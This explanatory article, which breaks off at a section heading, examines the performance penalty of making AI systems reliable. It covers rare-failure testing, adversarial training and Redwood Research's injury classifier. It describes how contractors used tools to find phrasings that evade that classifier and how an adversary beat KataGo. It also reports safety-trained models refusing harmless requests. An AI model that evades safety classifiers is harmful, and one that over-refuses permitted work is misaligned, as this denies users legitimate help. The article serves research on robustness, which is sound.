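# The cost of making AI systems reliable, and how implicit ensembles and distillation try to reduce it

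## What reliability means and what its penalty consists of

An AI system is reliable if very bad outputs almost never happen, even on inputs that are rare, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. This differs from usually being right. A hypothetical model that answers a shop's customers correctly 99% of the time makes about 10,000 mistakes over a million uses, which may be acceptable to the shop if most of them are wrong opening hours. But if the same model handled payments, where one kind of mistake would ruin the business, the shop might require less than one such mistake in a million uses. That requirement is ten thousand times stricter than 99% accuracy. The 99% figure also barely helps to judge whether the model meets it, because the 10,000 mistakes could include thousands of ruinous ones or none.

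Here, a failure is an output bad enough that it must almost never occur, not merely a mediocre answer. Keeping failures that rare usually reduces a system's ability or requires more computation, data or time. This is the performance penalty. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often call it the alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. A safe method is competitive if its penalty is small relative to the best unsafe alternative.

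### Average case and worst case

A model's average-case performance is how well it does across the inputs it usually receives, and its worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst. Let L(x) be the harm caused by the model's output on input x, and let D be the distribution of normal inputs. Ordinary training lowers the expected value of L(x) over D, while a worst-case guarantee bounds L(x) for every possible input, however unlikely it is under D.

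A reader's comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a middle ground called quantile-case performance. Engineers who run large websites routinely measure it as the delay that (say) 99% of requests stay under. Strictly speaking, the one-in-a-million requirement is of this kind, since it allows occasional failures. But a quantile is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that are rare in that distribution. Someone who finds the one input in a million that makes a payment system misbehave can send it a million times. Hostile inputs therefore push the requirement from failing very rarely towards never failing.

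The right measure of reliability depends on the stakes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where developers need to avoid the worst failures. For high-stakes settings, the paper proposes adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the model fail and then training on them.

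Older safety-critical industries write down their reliability requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast this target with the habit of judging AI agents (models that act through tools such as browsers and databases) by their average success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on whether an agent gives the same result when run again, still works when instructions are rephrased or tools break, and predicts when it is likely to be wrong. By these measures, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster.

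Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study and ran each of 191 tasks five times under normal conditions, which makes fewer than a thousand such runs per model. That is enough to detect everyday inconsistency, but it gives almost no information about failures that occur once in a million uses. They also found that the newest models break explicit rules (for example, by charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check) markedly less often than older ones, so reliability has improved in at least that respect.

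Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity, with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. This score can hide rare but grave violations. For example, a hypothetical agent that commits only minor violations, on 4% of tasks, would score 0.99, the same as one that commits only grave violations, on 1% of tasks. They therefore also report frequency and severity separately. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that averaging would obscure an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

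Rare failures are also hard to detect before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a failure occurs independently with probability p at each use, the chance of at least one in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A million uses have a 63% chance of producing it, and a billion uses a day would produce about a thousand failures daily. Because language models choose their words partly at random, a failure can occur even without an unusual input. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model nearly always refuses can still produce harmful instructions after enough repeated attempts.

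### Where the costs arise

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs on a large body of examples come close to the desired ones. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Both require time on expensive chips and the electricity to run them, but a developer pays for a training run once and for inference at every use. For a popular product, a safety method that doubles the cost of each answer can therefore easily cost more than one that doubles the cost of training.

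Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model.

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, and a rule for combining their answers, such as a vote, an average, or a test of whether they agree. Running five equally large members takes about five times as much computation as running one, and a vote cannot remove mistakes that the members make on the same inputs. Distillation trains one model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model or system, called the teacher. The teacher can be slow and need a lot of computation as long as the student is fast and needs little. The hope is that the student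 keeps the teacher's reliability as well as its answers.

### Four kinds of penalty

The penalty for reliability can be divided into lost ability, extra training cost, extra inference cost and delay. Two existing classifications cover most of these categories. One of them, from Jan Leike's 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led the safety team at OpenAI, separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

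A performance tax exists when the original model scores Z on some ability and the more aligned model scores less. Researchers had mostly measured this as a drop on standard benchmarks. Leike prefers to measure how much more compute the aligned model needs at inference to reach Z. If it can reach Z only by writing two answers every time and keeping the better one, inference compute doubles and the tax is 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, he gives a tax of 40%. A reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a discussion of the post, noticed that the tax should be 30%, because the other 90% of tasks still need only one answer and the total is therefore 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original compute.

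The measure is attractive because it expresses a loss of ability as a sum of money, but it has limits. Picking the best of the four answers also takes computation. More seriously, extra attempts only help if the model still has the ability. A model that has learned to refuse a whole class of legitimate requests will refuse all four times, and a larger inference budget won't change that. Leike himself counts such cases as performance taxes. One example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

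Development taxes are the researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback that alignment requires. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the language model it was built on, though he called this estimate "pretty rough". Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. A model ten times larger or smaller would have needed a similar effort, so the tax becomes a smaller share of the total cost as models grow.

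Time-to-deployment taxes are the weeks or months it takes to turn a raw model into one that is aligned enough to release. RLHF is slow partly because its steps run in sequence: collecting prompts, collecting example answers, fine-tuning on them, collecting comparisons, training the reward model, reinforcement learning, and a final round of human evaluation. By Leike's account, this process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but at the end of 2022 the company could get a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. He did not expect OpenAI to simply keep shortening the same pipeline, because more capable models would eventually need different techniques.

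These figures are all one insider's estimates and are nearly four years old. They also describe what it took to make a model helpful and mostly well behaved. Nobody claimed that InstructGPT would fail less than once in a million uses, so the figures are poor evidence of what reliability in the strict sense would take.

The other classification comes from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. A proposal can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, if a training procedure includes regular inspections of the model's inner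 workings, and the model is hardly ever transparent enough to pass, the procedure is not training competitive, however good the final product might have been. One of the proposals in the overview trains a model to imitate a large tree of people who consult one another. If such a tree cannot reproduce flashes of insight, and the hard problems need them, the resulting system is not performance competitive, even if it is cheap to train.

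Leike's taxes are amounts, while Hubinger's two questions have thresholds that depend on what rivals and customers will accept. They match the four kinds of penalty only loosely.

| Penalty | What someone gives up | Leike's term | Hubinger's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Tasks the system now does worse or refuses | Performance tax | Performance competitiveness |
| Extra inference cost | More computation for each answer | Performance tax, as he measures it | Mostly performance competitiveness |
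| Extra training cost | Computation, data and staff before release | Development tax | Training competitiveness |
| Delay | Time between the raw model and release | Time-to-deployment tax | Training competitiveness |

Developers can often exchange one penalty for another. An ensemble requires extra computation at every inference. Distilling the ensemble into one model moves much of that computation to training. A system that abstains, by declining to answer or handing the case to a person, may need little extra computation but handles fewer cases itself.

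### Consensus and the implicit ensemble

In the alignment literature, the idea of getting an ensemble's reliability without its overhead goes back at least to a February 2017 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wanted methods that were secure, competitive and scalable. A competitive method, in his sense, would add minimal overhead, loss of performance or restriction compared with unsafe AI, and ideally its share of the total cost would shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. He remarked that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguishes between getting people to accept the alignment tax, by persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through technical work. Implicit ensembles and distillation take the second approach.

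Christiano was worried that a model which does well on its training distribution can behave arbitrarily badly outside it, and also on a small part of it. Consensus was one of three approaches to this problem that he thought might scale and remain competitive, beside adversarial training and learning the right model in the first place. The reasoning behind it is simple. Developers may be fairly confident that at least one of many candidate models will handle new situations properly without knowing which. If all the candidates give the same answer, the good one gives it too, so the answer is right. If they disagree, the system should abstain. (This unanimity principle is stricter than the voting in Christiano's related scheme of reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable copies of a system into a more dependable one.)

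Running a hundred candidates would take roughly a hundred times as much compute as running one, which is too much for any competitive method. Christiano concluded that the ensemble would probably have to be represented implicitly, by a single model or calculation that produces the candidates' joint output without storing or running each of them.

A year later, in February 2018, he revised the list. He kept adversarial training, dropped consensus, and added verification, which means trying to prove that no input makes the system behave badly, and interpretability, which means looking inside a model to understand what it is computing. His example of an implicit ensemble was the Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over each parameter instead of a single number, so it represents many networks at once, weighted by how well they fit the data. *Uncertainty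 in Neural Networks* (2018) explains that many methods for computing those distributions work well on small problems but become infeasible with the number of parameters and data points in modern networks.

Christiano did not explain his own reasons. He wrote that useful techniques might still exist in that area but he had become too pessimistic to keep it on the list. The same revision includes a role for distillation under verification. Developers could use a slow, reliable model as the standard for verifying a fast one. The slow model could be very slow because it would not have to run once the system was in use.

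## Why removing rare failures is expensive

Implicit ensembles and distillation are worth using only if it costs too much to make a single model reliable directly, by looking for its rare failures and training until they stop. The developer has to pay for tests long enough to reveal those failures, and then for training that removes them.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a tester runs a system n times and sees no failures. If failures are again independent, with probability p per use, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes the result unlikely, so the tester can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value of p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or, taking natural logarithms, n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the borderline value is about 3/n.

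By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note for surgeons in the medical journal BMJ, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applies it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

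Three million trials is also the minimum. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the risk of error that the tester accepts. Lowering α from 5% to 1% raises the requirement to 4.6 million trials. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises it from three million to about 4.7 million. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about one in 28 million, so it has to be nearly thirty times more reliable than the developer wants to claim.

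All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count should strictly start again, because the new model is a different system. Even if a model passes every test on ordinary inputs, an attacker may still find inputs that make it fail. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan interviews Ziegler, lead author on the adversarial training paper introduced above, and quotes the paper's extreme example of a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input (a number that a standard formula computes from any text) begins with 80 zero bits. A random input has about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of meeting this condition, so random testing would almost certainly miss the problem, but someone who inspected the model's parameters might notice the trigger.

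Aerospace engineers faced the testing problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure is too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

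Butler and Finelli also checked whether developers could shorten the test by extrapolating from past repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target. Each repair leaves rarer bugs, which take longer to find, so finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

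Developers of language models are better off in one respect, because they can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real time to pass. If a system receives one input a day in use, but testers can feed it ten a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years.

Judging the outputs is the harder part. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Ziegler and colleagues assume that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. If a person needs 30 seconds per output, judging three million outputs takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. A second model could judge the outputs for much less money, but its own rare mistakes would limit what the test can establish.

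### Errors that build up over many steps

A low failure rate per step can still mean a high failure rate per task. If a task requires ten steps to succeed and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the task fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the time. With 100 steps, it fails 63% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, each step must fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. The flight software in Butler and Finelli's example processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To keep the mission's failure probability to one in a billion, the failure probability per input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

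The formula sometimes overstates how often tasks fail. If one flaw makes several steps fail together, the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. An agent that notices a mistake and tries again also fails less often than the formula predicts. Retrying helps with a failed search or a mistyped command, but much less with a payment that has already gone out.

The same arithmetic shows why success on long tasks is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose an agent makes unrecoverable mistakes at a constant rate per minute and completes four-hour tasks half the time. It would complete 80% of tasks that last 77 minutes and 99% of those that last three and a half minutes. Its failure rate would fall to one in a million only on tasks that last a fiftieth of a second.

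Real agents won't follow this curve exactly. Some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length, which can make the gap between the 50% and 80% lengths much wider than the threefold difference in this example. When the gap is wide, an agent that can sometimes complete a long task is still unreliable on much shorter ones. But you can infer very little from the gap about how often the agent does something ruinous, because 80% success is still far from the rates that matter here and an unfinished task is often just a mediocre result.

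### Diminishing returns from scale

Developers have usually improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data, so they might try to make them more reliable in the same way. Researchers describe the effect of size with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In a typical scaling law, error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the amount of computation, so cutting the error by a factor of r takes r^(1/a) times as much computation.

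When the exponent a is 0.5, cutting the error rate tenfold takes 100 times the computation. Going from one error in a hundred to one in a million requires four such cuts, or 100 million times the computation. A smaller exponent increases the computation sharply. At a = 0.3, a single tenfold cut takes more than 2,000 times as much.

Rare failures can be much easier to remove from a randomised algorithm than from a neural network. A randomised algorithm makes random choices as it runs, so running it again gives a fresh chance of the right answer. If it is right two times out of three on every input, taking the majority answer from about 120 runs pushes the error below one in a thousand, and about 235 runs push it below one in a million. The number of runs grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks, so each further tenfold cut takes about 40 more. Rerunning a neural network is less effective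 because it often repeats its mistake.

The argument from scaling laws has a gap because those laws mostly describe average error. As models grow, the rate of rare failures might fall faster or slower than the average. Finding out which would require tests long enough to observe those failures, and the numbers above make such tests difficult.

### Training against an attacker

Developers can also target rare failures directly with adversarial training. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal of the defence as a min-max problem:

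min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which in this study means changing each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner part of the formula is a search for the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part is a search for the parameters that keep the resulting loss low on average. The result is therefore a worst case over small changes to an image but an average over images, and it gives no guarantee about changes outside S.

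Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it:

1. Start with a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Trim any change that exceeds the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (ten times, in this study), and then train the network on the altered image.

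Each repetition needs about one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary training update. K repetitions followed by one update should take about K + 1 times as much compute as normal training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the real figure for ten repetitions at 9 times rather than 11, probably because an attack step can skip the part of the backward pass that works out how to change the parameters.

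Training with nine times as much computation doesn't solve the problem, even on very simple images. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. Ordinary classifiers get almost all of them right when there is no attack, but the best robust classifiers before this study got only 71% right under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

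Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on artificial images of varying quality. They fitted scaling laws to the results and used them to choose a better balance between model size and data. They then matched an earlier record with 20% less training computation and 70% less inference computation, so some of the computation previously used to achieve robustness was unnecessary. With more computation, they reached 74% robust accuracy. Training that model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million artificial images, compared with 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

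One of their scaling laws has the form L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as powers of N and D, with the diminishing returns described above. E stays the same as the model and dataset grow, though better artificial images lower it somewhat. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which is also around 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data. That is roughly a billion times the computation of their best run, and 25,000 high-end chips would need 3,000 years to do it.

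People score only about 90% because some attacks change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. A classifier that matched them would still get about one attacked image in ten wrong, though part of that error would be a fault in the test. The human study was small, and the 10³⁰ figure extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude for one dataset and one kind of attack, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number. A better training method, which Bartoldson and colleagues call for, could also change the curve.

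Making a model robust can also lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls this loss a "robustness tax". Its main example is DensePure, which in 2022 held the record for provable accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. DensePure classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. Another defence reduced accuracy on unaltered celebrity portraits from 99.4% to 94%.

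The essay also cites Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who proved in a simplified setting that accuracy and robustness can conflict. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose a classifier must distinguish two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

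If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% accuracy under the same attack, but its developer has given up about five points of accuracy on unattacked inputs. This conflict depends on the assumptions. If the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.01, the average would keep the right sign, and the developer could have both high accuracy and robustness.

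The example also suggests why robust training needs so much data. A classifier estimates how much weight to give each weak feature from its training examples, and those estimates contain random errors. On ordinary inputs, thousands of these small errors largely cancel out, but an attacker can shift each feature in the direction where its error favors the wrong answer, so the errors add up. The developer then needs more examples to make the errors small.

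Making language models larger seems to improve their robustness mainly when developers also train them against attacks. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, reports clear gains with size among adversarially trained models, but little improvement among models fine-tuned only on clean data. Highly capable systems can also be vulnerable. The 2023 essay describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

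### Redwood Research's injury filter

An attacker can type any text into a language model, not just make tiny changes to an existing input. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore tried to build a system that would avoid one kind of failure on every input. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and the system fails if the new sentence introduces a physical injury to a character. The researchers left the writing model unchanged and trained a second model, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence contains a new injury. The system keeps generating sentences until the classifier accepts one.

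The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 story excerpts that people had labelled. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one the team trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored below 5%, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and people checked the paraphrases that got past the classifier, which added 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score, which added another 4,904.

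The filter hardly affected the quality of the stories. When it was set to reject any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, human judges still preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. But the filter rejected 50–60% of the sentences that the writing model proposed, so the system had to write at least two, on average, for each one it used. By Leike's measure, that is an inference tax of 100% or more.

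The gain in robustness was modest. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. (The abstract in the conference version by Ziegler and colleagues calls this second change a tripling, but the average only slightly more than doubled.) On ordinary story excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Two misses are too few to tell whether the training made a real difference, since they are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler said that the team had hoped for many nines of reliability and called the results "a little bit disappointing".

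Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), writes in a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or removed blatant failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

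In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the injury when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. The more relevant test is how hard it is to find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself with the same tools. His reply implies that a developer who switches models can't rely on the old attacks to show that the new one is safe, and has to fund a new search.

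dmz thought that better execution might have helped, so the project is weak evidence that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small and had failed to learn even the attacks in its own training data. Most of those attacks were borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat that someone had cut the day before, because the contractors' instructions rewarded low scores and not blatant injuries. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks.

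dmz's proposed remedies include better attack tools, incentives to find the worst failures, and many small rounds of attack and retraining. Most of these need more skilled human work or more computation. They also have to be updated as the model changes, because the classifier may learn to recognise the style of the attacks. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from this. A classifier that has learned only the style can still fail on an injury described in a different one.

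## Capability lost when language models are trained for safety

Redwood's filter did not change the story-writing model, so the drawback was mostly extra computation. Developers usually also train the language model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which adds little computation to each answer. But the model uses the same parameters for refusals, translation and maths, so training it for one can make it worse at the others.

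### How the losses arise

Safety training is mostly fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. The model can lose skills that the new examples don't exercise, a problem called forgetting. If the examples are all refusals, for instance, nothing keeps the parameters near the values that made the model good at translation. When forgetting happens, scores fall on tasks unrelated to safety, and they fall further the longer the safety training lasts. The model still answers but makes more mistakes. Moving the parameters part of the way back toward their earlier values should restore some of the lost skill.

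Two objectives can also conflict on the same input. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a reward for helpfulness favours a detailed answer, while a reward for caution may favour a vague one. The resulting losses are probably concentrated on sensitive subjects, and continuing to train the model on its old skills won't remove them.

Developers can look for conflict between training objectives by comparing their gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how much each parameter affects that loss. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r that of the reasoning loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SAVeR²* that a safety step of size η changes reasoning performance by about η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If that sum is negative, the safety step makes reasoning worse. This test also detects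 forgetting, because the two losses can be computed on entirely different inputs.

The model may also learn too broad a rule and refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. A benchmark usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so someone has to read the outputs to tell refusals from errors. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. If the model refused 10% of the questions and still got 80% of the others right, the refusals account for the whole drop, and the model need not have lost any knowledge.

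### From early assistants to reasoning models

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that their interventions somewhat reduced the abilities of small models but did not hurt large ones. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that InstructGPT performed worse than GPT-3 on public benchmarks. They recovered much of the lost performance by combining the reinforcement learning updates with updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

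In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how the capabilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, changed during training. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, which is consistent with forgetting. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later.

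The loss can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions. They updated all its parameters over five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The responses came from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response contains the same short thought followed by a refusal. The other dataset, a sample from SafeChain, contains long chains of reasoning. To measure harmfulness, they asked the model 1,000 risky questions and had a second model judge the answers.

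| Model | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

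Training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three benchmarks than the chat model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the risky questions harmfully. The computation required was negligible, since the DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight high-end chips.

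Huang and colleagues tested two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, but only on GPQA. Each lost about 15 points after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, one of them, LIMO, lost eight points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that a model loses less when the safety examples resemble its own writing.

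Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, confirmed the loss in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Its average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% before safety training to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, 40.7% with the STAR-1 dataset and 21.1% with the R1-ACT dataset. Training on more refusals did more damage. The model scored 56.6% on a reasoning test after training on 100 DirectRefusal examples, and 16.4% after training on 600.

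*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of capability that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and notes that a slight loss remains even after the known remedies. That is probably too strong, because some newer methods lose less than a point on average, though several of those results look less impressive once you count false refusals.

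### False refusals

XSTest is a test set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original s1.1-7B model refused none of them. Xie and colleagues found that, after training on about 1,000 examples, the model refused 50% with DirectRefusal, 51% with STAR-1 and 19% with R1-ACT. The R1-ACT examples teach the model to judge whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer, and they include harmless requests that it should answer.

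Xie and colleagues then trained the model on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful requests. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 38% to 88%, but the model now refused 56% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Teaching a model to refuse therefore takes few examples, and most of the difficulty is in teaching it which requests not to refuse.

Safety training can make a model much less useful while barely lowering its scores on maths and science reasoning benchmarks. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) trained small Qwen3 reasoning models on DirectRefusal while limiting how far their parameters could change. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost less than one point of average reasoning accuracy, but its false refusals on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 61.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 0.2 points, and its false refusals rose from 0.8% to 32%.

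Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, blame a common training method in which the model memorises explicit safety rules and comes to associate them with refusing. They instead train it to decide for itself when to look up the rules, much as it would call a search tool. (Separate filters also cause false refusals, but a developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model.)

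### Averaging the weights from before and after

If forgetting comes from parameters that have moved too far, an obvious remedy is to move them part of the way back. Lin and colleagues did this by averaging two versions of the same model. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before RLHF and θ₁ for those after it, the combined model is

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single model of the original size, so it needs no extra computation at inference. A developer can also try many values of λ without training again. (Researchers also average reward models, to make the training signal more robust.)

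Remedies should be compared by how much ability each preserves at a given level of reward, because stopping training early also preserves ability. By this measure, averaging beat nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties for moving the parameters, and low-rank updates (described below). Lin and colleagues also tried replaying old training text, as InstructGPT's developers had done. Even with four times as much old text as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect this was because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the original training data.

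Lin and colleagues use a simplified model to suggest why averaging two networks can work. In the model, each network relies on many weak clues, any of which can fail. If the two networks perform similar tasks with different clues, their average can use both sets, which are unlikely to fail together. The layers closest to the input probably do the most similar work in both networks, since translation and polite conversation both need a good representation of words. When Lin and colleagues averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.

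They therefore divided the network into three parts and chose a separate λ for each. On Zephyr-7B-β, an openly available chat model, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, also rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some capability is still lost. Their results also don't show how averaging affects rare failures. Averaging in the parameters from before RLHF might bring back some of the behaviour that RLHF had removed.

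### Smaller updates

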